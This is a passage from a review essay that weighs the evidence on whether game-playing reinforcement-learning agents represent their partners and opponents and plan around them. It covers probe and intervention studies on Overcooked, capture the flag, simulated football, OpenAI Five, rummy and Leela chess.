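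Every partner used the same two frozen networks, one for preparing ingredients and one for serving soup. Partners differed only in how many time steps they had to wait between actions. The researchers set this wait separately for each subtask, so a partner could prepare quickly but serve slowly. The waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing. The learning agent could not see them, but it had an extra action that set its partner's subtask.

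An example with invented numbers shows why the partner's speed at each job matters. Suppose each soup takes ten preparing actions and ten serving actions. The agent can do either job every second step, while its partner can prepare on every step but serve only on every ninth. If the partner prepares and the agent serves, the partner needs 10 steps per soup and the agent 20, so the pair can finish a soup every 20 steps. If they swap, the partner needs 90 steps per soup, so the pair works less than a quarter as fast.

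The agent trained with varied partners delivered more soup than both a network without memory and a recurrent agent trained with a single partner. It also matched partners to their faster subtask more closely than either. The test partners were new only in a fairly narrow sense, because they had new combinations of speeds but otherwise behaved like the training partners. The researchers also trained each type of agent five times per kitchen and kept the best policy, so the results show what this training can produce but may not be typical of it.

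Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each subtask from the agent's hidden state, averaged over the game so far. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent gained experience of its partner. Accuracy also rose for the single-partner agent and for a "non-influential" agent, which had trained with the full range of partners but could not direct them. It was highest for the agent that had varied partners and could direct them, lower for the single-partner agent, and lowest for the non-influential agent.

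This comparison is the most informative part of the study because it separates meeting varied partners from needing to know about them. The non-influential agent met every kind of partner but encoded the least about them. If variety were enough to make agents model one another, it should have encoded more than the single-partner agent. This counts against the simplest version of the view that other agents push a learner towards modelling them, but it doesn't test the arms-race version, because these partners never adapted.

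The likely reason is that an agent that cannot direct its partner can manage by reacting to what it sees. If the pot is empty, it fetches onions, and if a soup is ready, it serves it. It doesn't need to know why a job is lagging. Reactive policies also do well on many other cooperative benchmarks. Consistent with this explanation, Mon-Williams and colleagues also report that when they made the learning agent faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work alone.

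The single-partner agent is a useful control. Its training did not require it to learn how partners differ, yet probes could still decode some of the difference from its hidden state. A recurrent network that keeps track of pots and soups will probably encode some information about how fast the work is getting done, whoever is doing it. Only probe performance above this level is good evidence that training with varied partners taught an agent something about them. Mon-Williams and colleagues do not report probes on an untrained network or on raw observations, so the single-partner agent has to stand in for both.

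The comparison with the non-influential agent is harder to interpret. That agent could not choose its partner's subtask, so the researchers switched the subtask halfway through its recorded games. Until then, the agent had little chance to find out how fast the partner was at the other subtask, whereas an agent that assigns subtasks can test both at any time. Part of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from what each agent could observe. Running all three networks on the same recorded games would remove this problem. The probes were also trained and tested on games with the same 46 partners, so their accuracy does not show that they could infer the speed of a new partner.

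### A change of partner and a blindfold

In a second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues changed the partner's abilities during a game. In half of the training games, the abilities switched at a random moment. In the test games, a partner that was fast at preparing and slow at serving became slow at preparing and fast at serving after 300 of 600 steps. Soup production fell and then recovered. The agent mostly assigned its partner to preparing before the switch and to serving afterwards. Its hidden states also moved towards those from games in which the partner was fast at serving throughout.

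The agent clearly responds to evidence during the game without any change to its weights. But it might be following a much simpler rule of giving the partner the other job whenever production drops. That rule requires a memory of recent production and the current order, but no estimate of how fast the partner is at either subtask. Testing the agent with a partner that becomes slow at both subtasks would help distinguish these explanations. An agent following the rule would keep switching the partner back and forth, while an agent that estimates both speeds should soon settle on the better assignment.

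In a third experiment, the agent could not see its partner. This blind agent observed only its own position, its orientation and what it was holding. Its partner's role was always to prepare ingredients, but with some probability it acted at random. With six new partners in each of five kitchens, the blind recurrent agent delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game. A recurrent agent trained with a single partner averaged 5.8, and a network without memory averaged 1.08.

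Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents developed internal representations of their partners, but they report only performance for this experiment, with no probe. The gap between 9.43 and 1.08 has several possible causes, because a blind cook without memory also cannot remember where it has been or whether it has already filled the pot. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more relevant, but the six test partners acted at random either at most 10% or at least 90% of the time. The agent could do well by learning from its own experience whether onions were appearing in the pot, and fetching them itself if they were not.

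The blind agents also slightly complicate the main result. They could not direct their partners, but they apparently benefited from distinguishing good partners from bad ones, because that determined how much of the work they should do themselves. If so, knowledge of a partner can be useful for reasons other than directing it.

### A partner or a piece of equipment

These agents probably do model their partners in the usual sense of opponent modelling, for which information about a co-player's abilities is enough. But the partner in the main experiment has no preferences of its own and changes jobs whenever the agent tells it to. The agent would face the same problem with a machine that had two settings, each running at a hidden speed. It would have to try both settings, remember how much work got done, and choose the better one. A probe would presumably find the machine's speeds in the agent's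 hidden state as well.

This is what we would expect if the task determines what an agent learns. A partner whose abilities stay fixed during a game is part of the environment, like an icy floor whose slipperiness a robot has to learn. Mon-Williams and colleagues go further, writing that "social intelligence can emerge from specific environmental pressures". Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that an agent can estimate a partner's hidden rate of work and act on it, and that it does so more when the estimate is useful. Knowledge of what a partner wants or can see would be harder to explain as learning about the environment, but the agent in their experiments did not need to consider its partners' wants or sight.

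The agent may be storing its own orders rather than the partner's speed. An agent that has decided to keep its partner on serving has to remember that order or keep repeating it, and good orders match the partner's strengths. A probe could therefore predict the speeds fairly well from the agent's memory of its own decisions. The non-influential agent has no such decisions to remember, which could partly explain why the probe is less accurate on it. To rule this out, researchers could probe only games in which the agent gave the same orders and check whether the probe still distinguished a partner with waits of 1 and 3 from one with waits of 7 and 9.

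### A goal that could be decoded but not changed

None of the studies so far edited an agent's information about its partner to see whether its behaviour would change accordingly. Cao's personal research post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026) describes a small attempt to do this. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid, and each has to reach a private goal at the end of one of three corridors. They lose reward if they collide in a corridor entrance. Agent A never receives B's goal, but it can watch B move. The agents used a version of the DRC network that Bush and colleagues had studied in Sokoban.

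Cao trained linear probes to predict B's corridor from A's memory. At the first step the F1 score was 0.344, about what guessing would give, and by step five it was 0.903. Cao then added the probe's direction for a false corridor to A's memory during a game. A's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its route did not change. The immediate effect was larger than that of a random vector only for the right-hand corridor, where it was just 1.35 times as large.

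Cao suspects the probe found a direction that predicts B's goal but is not the one A's policy uses. That could well be right, but the design also allows two simpler explanations. First, A already knows which corridor it has to reach, so a false belief about B might at most make it wait or take a different path to the entrance. Second, the grid is small enough that B may already be in its corridor, or right in front of it, by step five. A's memory would then reveal B's goal just by recording where B is. Cao does not report a probe on the raw grid to check this.

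Cao considers it a serious problem that the two agents shared one set of weights, which could make A's apparent representation of B an artefact. Sharing weights does not pass B's private goal to A, because each copy has its own memory and observations, so any information about that goal in A's memory must come from observing B. But shared weights do change what the result means, because whatever A has learned about its own movements also applies to a copy of itself. The network could predict its partner by reusing the computation it uses to choose its own route, and such a prediction might fail completely with a partner that moves differently. The remedy is to train the agents with separate weights and then test the probe while A plays with a partner it has not trained with.

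Cao also tried to train two agents on Sokoban levels designed for one player. One agent solved the puzzles while the other stood in a corner, where it avoided adding to the penalties for each step. The idle partner gave the first agent very little to model. Like the faster cook that ignored its partner, the first agent didn't need to cooperate because it could manage alone. Cao knew of no ready-made levels that require two players.

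The next attempt used pretrained Overcooked agents, whose networks compress the whole kitchen into 64 numbers before passing it to memory. When Cao injected the direction for the concept "dish", the team's score fell by 20 points. Because the memory has no map-like layout, Cao could not tell which dish the edit referred to or who was meant to be holding it. The lower score could also mean that the edit had merely disrupted the network.

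### Removing partner information

Two neuroscience studies provide better-controlled interventions. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, compared pairs of mice with pairs of artificial agents. In the artificial task, an explorer earns reward for visiting new squares and a chaser for colliding with it. The agents compete rather than cooperate, but they had separate weights, so Cao's worry does not apply. A classifier could decode whether the other agent was approaching or escaping from the chaser's and explorer's recurrent networks. It could not do so for agents trained without reward for collisions, but those agents also could not see each other, so the difference is weaker evidence than it seems.

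The researchers then looked for shared dimensions, which are directions in the two networks along which the agents' activity rose and fell together. Agents trained without collision rewards had almost none, even when they could see each other, so seeing the same scene is not enough to produce them. The researchers also removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the trained chaser's hidden state before the network chose each action. The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of random activity caused no significant decline.

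The chaser therefore needs something in those ten dimensions to chase. They contain information about the explorer's behaviour, but even a chaser that only reacts needs to register where the explorer is now, and would be equally unable to chase without that information. Removing activity can show that a network depends on it, but not whether it represented a perception or a prediction. To distinguish the two, the experimenter would have to replace the information with a specific false version and find that the chaser goes to the wrong place.

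Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, studied cooperation in mice and artificial agents. Two mice had to poke their noses into separate ports within 0.75 seconds of each other to get water, and pairs of artificial agents learned a similar task. The agents learned to wait when their partner was far away. Their recurrent networks came to represent more information about the partner, and some units became active when an agent decided to wait or to proceed. Disrupting those units made the agents cooperate less well. But the units encode the agent's own next action, so the experiment shows that the agents need them for good timing. It does not show that the agents act on a model of their partner.

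More recent work gives the clearest sign that an agent's behaviour depends on who its partner is. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an Overcooked agent in constantly changing kitchens with a pool of partners, some of which were clumsy because they had been saved early in their own training. A linear classifier could tell from the agent's memory whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. A classifier could not do this for a comparison agent that had trained in changing kitchens but only with itself.

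The researchers also compared the agent's behaviour in the same situation with different partners. In one kitchen, it is holding an onion and can put it in either of two pots. With a skilled partner, it usually drops the onion in the nearer pot, which it can expect its partner to help fill. With a clumsy partner, it prefers the pot where its onion will complete a soup. The visible situation is the same, so the difference must come from what the agent remembers, and a purely reactive policy could not produce it. However, this is a single example that the researchers chose, and they did not edit the agent's memory to confirm that its record of the partner's skill caused the difference.

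Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained this agent both to earn reward and to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does next. The comparison agent had neither the prediction task nor the varied partners, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the information about skill. The agent performed worse when the researchers removed the prediction task, which suggests that reward and varied partners alone do not teach it everything useful about its partners. The researchers add that its memory captures a partner's broad level of skill but not what that partner intends to do.

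They also found that changing the kitchen does not by itself prevent co-adaptation. In a simple game where two agents must meet at one of two goals, agents trained only with themselves coped well when the goals moved, but did worse with partners from other training runs. When both the goals and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners.

### Swapping memories between games

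Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting an agent with the hidden state from an earlier game with the same partner, to see whether it adapts faster than an agent starting from nothing. This experiment would come much closer to an answer. A more demanding version would use activation patching to give the agent the memory of the wrong partner. Midway through a game with a partner that is fast at serving, the experimenter would replace the agent's hidden state with one saved when the kitchen looked the same in a game with a partner that is fast at preparing.

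If the agent relies on a stored model of its partner, then after the swap it should start giving orders that suit the earlier partner and correct itself as evidence builds up. Soup production should fall and then recover, much as it did when the partner's abilities really changed. Swapping in a memory from another game with the same kind of partner should do little harm, which would show that the swap itself is not the problem. If the agent keeps giving good orders after either swap, it is probably reacting to the state of the kitchen, as we would expect if agents can do without such models.

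The whole hidden state also contains the agent's last order, so a successful swap would not show whether the agent remembers its partner's speeds or only its own decision. The experimenter would then need to change the encoded speeds without changing the order. The agent should then expect the other job to go faster and reassign its partner, without having seen any drop in production.

Even that result would not show whether agents represent partners differently from equipment. Testing this would require training a second group of agents with machines that have the same hidden speeds as the partners and respond to the same orders. The task explains what the agents learned if both groups encode the speeds equally well and, in a single agent trained with both partners and machines, a probe trained on the partners' speeds also decodes the machines' speeds. If agents learn more about partners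 than about equally useful machines, the presence of another agent has also affected what they learn.

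## What agents trained by self-play and in populations encode about opponents

Opponents gain from being hard to predict, whereas partners usually gain from being predictable, so an agent trained in competition may have more reason to learn about its co-players and more trouble doing so. Three large projects, published between 2018 and 2021, looked for such knowledge inside agents that had learned team games. All three found some, but they provide much less evidence of how the agents use it.

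### Flags, bases and fallen players

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together to play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to take the other's flag and carry it back to their own base. A player tagged by an opponent returns to base and drops the flag if carrying it. Every game has a new map, and each agent sees only its own screen. The training system drew teammates and opponents from the population, favouring agents of similar skill. After about 450,000 games, the agents won more often than strong human players.

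To find out what information the agents encoded, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and applied each to five moments, from 20 steps before the present to 20 steps after it. They then tested whether a linear probe could read each of the resulting 200 facts from the agent's hidden state. If the five moments are evenly spaced, 80 facts are about the past, 40 about the present and 80 about the future. Some of the future facts are about the agent itself, such as whether it will soon be in the opponents' base, so fewer than 80 can be about what a teammate or opponent will do.

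Even those facts are a weak test of prediction. The agents act 15 times a second, so the most distant future fact is only 1.3 seconds away. A player running at a nearby flag will usually have picked it up by then, and a probe could predict this from the player's position and speed. The agents' design also encouraged some forecasting, because a slow part of the network had to predict what a faster part would compute over the next few steps.

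Jaderberg and colleagues scored each probe by how often it rated a random moment when the answer was "yes" above a random moment when it was "no", so guessing scores 50%. The probes did especially well on facts about the past. The probe for whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% on an agent trained by self-play.

The whole gap can't be credited to training in a population, because the self-play agent also had a simpler memory and fixed rewards, while the population's rewards evolved during training. A separate test, in which two copies of an agent fetched flags with no opponents, shows how much these other differences can matter. The self-play agent collected 9 flags per match. Training in a population raised this to 14, evolving the rewards raised it to 23, and the more elaborate memory raised it to 37.

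The researchers also found a neuron that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. After about 45,000 training games this information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 a single neuron signalled it. Another neuron signalled that an opponent was holding a flag. A single neuron is in one respect more convincing than a probe, which is a trained classifier and can combine information scattered across many neurons. But the neuron for opponents responded both to the sight of the flag carrier and to the on-screen display of flag status, so it may simply summarise what the agent can see.

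The capture-the-flag study compared its agents with an untrained network, but not with probes on the screen image. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) did include a comparison with probes on the agents' input. Populations of 16 agents learned to play two-a-side football with simulated human bodies. They first learned to move by imitating recordings of people, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played matches. The agents observed the positions and speeds of the ball and the other players directly, so a linear probe on these observations was a natural baseline. The table gives the probe accuracy on the observations, then on the agent's memory. Guessing would give 50%.

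| Fact about a player | The agent itself | Its teammate | An opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the ball | 65% → 88% | 62% → 84% | 62% → 80% |
| Within 2 metres of the ball | 75% → 92% | 69% → 87% | 67% → 82% |
| Intercepting the ball | 65% → 70% | 75% → 69% | 71% → 79% |
| On the ground | 98% → 99% | 87% → 79% | 85% → 68% |

The memory makes it much easier to tell which player is near the ball. As in the landmark experiment, part of this gain may come only from comparing distances. Even an untrained network might help a linear probe do that, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. They also split moments at random between the probes' training and test sets, so almost identical moments from the same game could appear in both, which probably inflates the scores. Jaderberg and colleagues avoided this by testing on whole games left out of the probes' training set.

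The bottom row is more surprising. Whether an opponent has fallen over is harder to read from the agent's memory than from its observations, so the network seems to discard some of this information. Liu and colleagues suggest that this information matters less to the agent's behaviour, but an agent trying to get past an opponent would surely benefit from knowing that the opponent was on the ground.

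### Forecasts up to ninety seconds ahead

The longest forecasts come from OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy the towers and other buildings that protect each other's base, on a map that hides much of what the enemy is doing. Five copies of one recurrent network control the five heroes, each with its own hidden state. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. Berner and colleagues also ask whether an agent that attacks a tower had planned the attack or was only doing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds.

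Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained decoders (small multilayer networks) to predict events, such as the fall of a particular building, from the agent's hidden state. The decoders learned alongside the agent, but errors in their building predictions did not change the agent's weights, so training did not push the agent to make its hidden state easier to decode.

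The decoders learned to match a label that rises towards 1 as the event approaches:

y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t), with γ = 1 − 1/900.

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. The label for an event 300 steps away is therefore (1 − 1/900)³⁰⁰, or about 0.72. OpenAI Five acts 7.5 times a second, so 300 steps take 40 seconds. The label is 0.78 for an event 30 seconds away and 0.47 for one 90 seconds away.

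Training data came in slices of 256 steps, or about 34 seconds, so many events fell outside the slice. For these, training used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice in place of the missing data. Suppose a tower will fall in 300 steps and the slice ends in 100. With 200 steps left, a good decoder should output about 0.80 at the end of the slice. Discounting this over the first 100 steps gives 0.80 × 0.895, or 0.72, the same value as discounting over all 300 steps.

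The output mixes how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. A value of 0.36 could mean an even chance that the tower will fall in 40 seconds, or near certainty that it will fall in about two minutes.

Raiman and colleagues tested decoders for different versions of the agent on 1,000 self-play games. A new version appeared after every 32 weight updates, according to Berner and colleagues. Predictions of which buildings the agent's own team would destroy were at their best by about version 10,000, while predictions of which buildings the enemy would destroy were still improving when training ended at version 56,000. Decoders for later versions also made correct predictions further in advance.

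The difference in timing makes sense because the agent helps to choose its own team's targets, so its hidden state can reveal them as soon as it has learned to pursue targets consistently. It has to predict the enemy's targets from partial views of what the enemy is doing. The continued improvement fits the arms-race argument, since the opponents were improving too. But the enemy was usually a copy of the agent, so, as in Cao's experiment, the agent may have predicted it by reusing the computation behind its own choices.

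Raiman and colleagues also ran the decoders on OpenAI Five's games against the world champions. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later OpenAI Five was close to destroying them. In the second, they predicted that OpenAI Five would go on to attack another tower, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero arrived to defend it. The researchers conclude that OpenAI Five plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

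The evidence supports forecasting better than it supports planning. An experienced spectator can often predict which tower will fall next from where the heroes are gathering and how damaged the tower is, and would revise that forecast if a defender appeared, all without taking part in anyone's plan. A decoder with several layers could make the same inference if the hidden state recorded positions and damage. Raiman and colleagues do not report decoders trained on the raw observations or on an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the forecasting the agent had already done.

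Forecasts in the hidden state could also have a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI Five has a second output, called a value function, which estimates future reward so that training can measure whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The value function uses the same hidden state as the policy. The reward counts the buildings that the team destroys and subtracts whatever the enemy earns, so a good estimate requires some idea of which buildings each side is about to lose. Training would therefore probably put the enemy's objectives into the hidden state even if the policy never used them.

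The value function may also explain some of the probe results in capture the flag, where it again shares the policy's memory and a capture by either side can affect the reward. Neither project reports a causal intervention to test whether the policy uses the forecasts.

### Moving one player on the pitch

Liu and colleagues did intervene, though on the game and not on the network. Their method, counterfactual policy divergence, measures how much the agent's choice of action depends on the position of a single object:

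1. Set up a starting position and record the probability that the agent gives to each action.
2. Move one object, such as an opponent, to a random place on the pitch and leave everything else alone.
3. Record the new probabilities and calculate how far they are from the old ones.
4. Repeat for many starting positions and average the results.

The distance in the third step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With s as the original situation and s′ as the altered one, it is

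D = Σ_a π(a | s′) log( π(a | s′) / π(a | s) ).

Suppose the chaser from the earlier example would step left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. The experimenter moves the runner, and both probabilities become 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If moving the runner did not change the probabilities, the divergence would be zero. The football agents choose from a continuous range of movements, so their divergence is an integral instead of a sum.

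After about five hours of training, moving the ball produced a divergence in the agents' behaviour 40 times as large as moving the teammate did and 700 times as large as moving either opponent did. By the end of training, about six weeks later, these ratios had fallen to less than 5 for the teammate and about 10 for either opponent. The other players' influence had also grown in absolute terms.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in behaviour, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the agent's actions. A ratio of 700 means that moving the ball shifted the agent's actions about 26 times as far as moving an opponent did, and a ratio of 10 means about 3 times as far. Even so, opponents went from having almost no effect on the agents to having a considerable effect.

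The change in play fits these measurements. At first, both teammates ran after the ball and got in each other's way. Later, one usually went for the ball while the other often moved up the pitch, and long passes became more common.

This is good evidence that the agents use information about where opponents are. It is only weak evidence that they predict what opponents will do, because a player that always swerves away from the nearest opponent would also change its actions when the opponent moved. The researchers measured this on the first step of a game, with the agent's memory in a random state, so the agent had no record of how anyone had been playing. To isolate prediction, they would have to keep every player in the same position and vary only an opponent's earlier behaviour.

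Another result comes closer to planning. Probes could predict future events better from the memories of stronger agents. But this result averages over events involving the agent, its teammate and its opponents, so it may not reflect better prediction of opponents. A stronger agent also falls over less and keeps the ball longer, which makes its own future easier to predict.

Second, the researchers staged situations in which a pass to a teammate on one wing should help. Late in training, the agents' value estimates were somewhat higher when the ball was travelling towards the teammate's side, with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4. The player with the ball kicked it to that side 60% of the time, while a random choice would do so 50% of the time. Planning involves estimating how good an outcome would be, but these estimates could have shaped the policy during training without playing any part in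 the decision to pass.

### Hidden cards

More recent work has turned to card games, where an opponent's hand is hidden. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a network to play Indian Rummy, in which two players draw and discard cards until one of them can arrange all 13 in sets and sequences. Mohan then used a linear probe on the network's activations to predict the opponent's hand. The 13 cards the probe ranked most likely included 47.2% of the hand on average, or about six cards. Card counting, which treats every card not known to be elsewhere as equally likely, identified 37.3%, or about five.

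Mohan takes this as evidence that the network has learned to infer hidden cards from what the opponent draws and discards. Card counting is too weak a baseline to show this, though it may be true. When an opponent takes a card from the face-up pile, everyone knows where it went, but card counting treats it as no more likely to be in the opponent's hand than an unseen card. The network receives a record of these pick-ups in its input. The probe's extra card per hand could come largely from that record. Training a probe directly on the input would test this.

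The rummy network also learned without opponents that adapted to it. It first imitated games played by a search program, then trained against two fixed, rule-based opponents. It later won 53.9% of its games against the strongest search program tested, which it had not faced during reinforcement learning. If the network does infer hidden cards, it did not need adaptive opponents to learn how.

Sokota and colleagues designed their Stratego program to use its beliefs when choosing actions, but it is not known whether an agent that learns its beliefs from reward alone does the same. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used linear probes to look for an opponent's strategy or secret card inside language models playing simple games. In its subtitle, the paper attributes the models' difficulties to "Broken Links Between Observations, Beliefs, and Actions". Language models learn mostly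 from text, so these results cannot establish how an agent trained by playing games works.

### From knowing to planning

The agents in all three team games encode information about their opponents, and at least some of it improves with training. Most of what the researchers looked for concerns the state of the game, such as who has the flag or which tower will fall. In none of the three projects do they report looking for a record of a particular opponent's traits, such as whether it takes risks or prefers one route. The view that strong play needs no opponent model is compatible with agents encoding the game's state, so these results are only weak evidence against it.

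A test with human players suggests how useful such a record could be. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to play repeatedly against a fixed pair of agents on a single complex map. After six hours, the testers were winning consistently. They had mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their attacks to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. The testers built up a model of their opponents and planned around it, while the agents could not learn from one game to the next because their weights were fixed.

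No one has tested whether the agents plan with what they encode about opponents. Suppose OpenAI Five's hidden state contains a forecast that the enemy will attack a certain tower. The forecast might affect only the value function, trigger a stored defensive routine, or be used to compare possible responses. An experimenter could distinguish these by inserting a false forecast of an attack. If only the value function uses it, the estimated reward should fall while the heroes carry on as before. If it triggers a routine, the heroes should go to defend the tower even when they are too far away to save it. If the agent plans, they should defend the tower when they can reach it in time, and otherwise do something more useful, such as attacking a building that the enemy has left unguarded.

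## Does a chess network look ahead through its opponent's replies?

Chess offers the closest look so far at planning inside a network trained for an adversarial game. Both players see the whole board and take turns, so an agent only has to consider how its opponent could answer each move, without also having to infer hidden information such as the opponent's location or cards. Planning then means tracing a line of play that includes both the agent's moves and the opponent's replies.

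### Leela's network without its search

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Researchers looking for learned lookahead switch off the search and study the network alone. Given one position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass. A bot that chose its moves using only the network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

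Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each word or word fragment. Fifteen layers update these lists in turn, partly through attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. The last step scores a move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. If the network stores information about later moves in a similar way, that information should be in the lists for the squares where those moves begin or end.

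Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They first retrained the network slightly to ignore earlier positions in the game, which it normally receives along with the current one, and it played as well as before. With only the current board as input, it has no record of whether its opponent has been playing cautiously or recklessly. This result supports the view that an agent can play well without a model of the individual opponent, at least in games without hidden information. The network may still have learned how competent players in general tend to reply.

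### A puzzle with a knight sacrifice

In one of the puzzles, White can force checkmate. Chess researchers often count each player's turn as a separate move:

1. White moves a knight to g6, giving check.
2. Black's only legal reply is to capture the knight with the pawn on h7, which opens the h-file.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4 and checkmates the king along that file.

The first move looks like a mistake to anyone who stops calculating after the second move, because White has lost a knight for nothing. White's next move, rook to h4, makes the sacrifice work.

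To find puzzles of this kind, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to one of the player's winning moves, since simple heuristics might solve it. They also discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong, because they would not have known which line to look for inside the network. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50% probability, so that the follow-up would be predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

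The results therefore describe Leela at its best in sharp tactical positions and do not measure how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent replies on the square that the player has just moved to, usually by capturing the piece there.

### Traces of the follow-up

The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made an altered board by adding or removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They chose alterations that made Leela abandon the winning move but barely affected the small network, so that the difference would matter mainly to a player who saw the tactic. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook's landing square and the king. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced its activations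 for one square at one layer with those from the altered board.

Overwriting h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The early and late effects are easy to explain, since the two boards differ at h6 and the chosen piece will land on g6. The effect of overwriting h4 is surprising because the rook is still on d4 and will move to h4 only after Black has replied.

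The same pattern holds on average across the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect as a drop in the log odds of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, overwriting the follow-up's landing square lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, which would take a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would take 50% to 37%.

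The second kind of evidence comes from an attention head that often carries this information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square (from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle). Jenner and colleagues cut this connection by setting one attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

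Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the follow-up. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose connections resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the knight puzzle, for example, their test would block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4 but still let the network represent the rook's move from d4. The network should then fail to detect that a rook on h4 gives checkmate. They ran this test on puzzles whose best line continues beyond the follow-up, and in 60% of them the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect. This comes close to the test for lookahead proposed earlier, because it interferes with information about the consequences of a move the player has not yet made.

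Third, they trained a probe to name the follow-up's landing square. The probe gives each square y the score

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t,

where h_y is the network's list of numbers for that square, h_t is the list for the first move's landing square, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. The square with the highest score was correct in 92% of test puzzles. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe reached only 15%, so training must have put most of this information there or made it much easier to read.

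Leela may be detecting a standard pattern, a knight sacrifice followed by a rook check on the h-file, rather than looking ahead. It may have encountered this pattern thousands of times. But the detector would also need to check whether a rook can reach h4, and the more kinds of piece, squares and lines it covers, the less it differs from lookahead.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested how general the mechanism is by examining moves further ahead in the same network. The player makes the first, third, fifth and seventh moves of a line, and the opponent makes those in between. Overwriting the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Overwriting the seventh move's landing square had only a small effect, and a probe predicted that square only slightly more accurately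 than it did on a random network. The limit of the network's look-ahead therefore seems to be around seven moves, four of them the player's own.

The head that carries information from the third move back to the first also carries it back from the fifth, and a little from the seventh. It responds most strongly when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves somewhere else, and this pattern holds throughout the line. Memorised openings or mating positions would be unlikely to produce such regularity. A second head has a similar role, mainly in puzzles that do not end in checkmate, so the network seems to have several specialised mechanisms instead of one general procedure. Cruz still leaves open whether this is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

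Planning also involves weighing options, so Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met all the conditions. Overwriting the follow-up square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This suggests that Leela looks ahead along both lines in a single pass.

This is weaker evidence that the network compares lines of play. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the rest. The network may compute each line separately and compare them only when it turns scores into probabilities. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found much the same in a newer Leela network. The components that most influenced its top two moves overlapped by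 only 7% on average, and the components behind one move affected each other much more than they affected those behind the other. Even so, scoring several moves by their later consequences and picking the highest score is a simple form of planning.

### The missing replies

All of these traces concern the player's own moves. The opponent replies between them, and the mate on h4 is possible only if the pawn captures on g6. Yet Jenner and colleagues found that the reply's landing square mattered little when it differed from the first move's. Cruz found no type of puzzle in which a separate landing square for one of the opponent's replies, the second or fourth move, had a significant direct effect.

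The network contains information about the opponent's replies, which are the second and fourth moves. Cruz's probes predicted the landing squares of these moves with high accuracy, although they were less accurate on the fourth move than on the fifth, which is the player's own. Part of the accuracy on the second move may come from the visible board, because probes on a random network also did noticeably better on the first two moves than on later ones.

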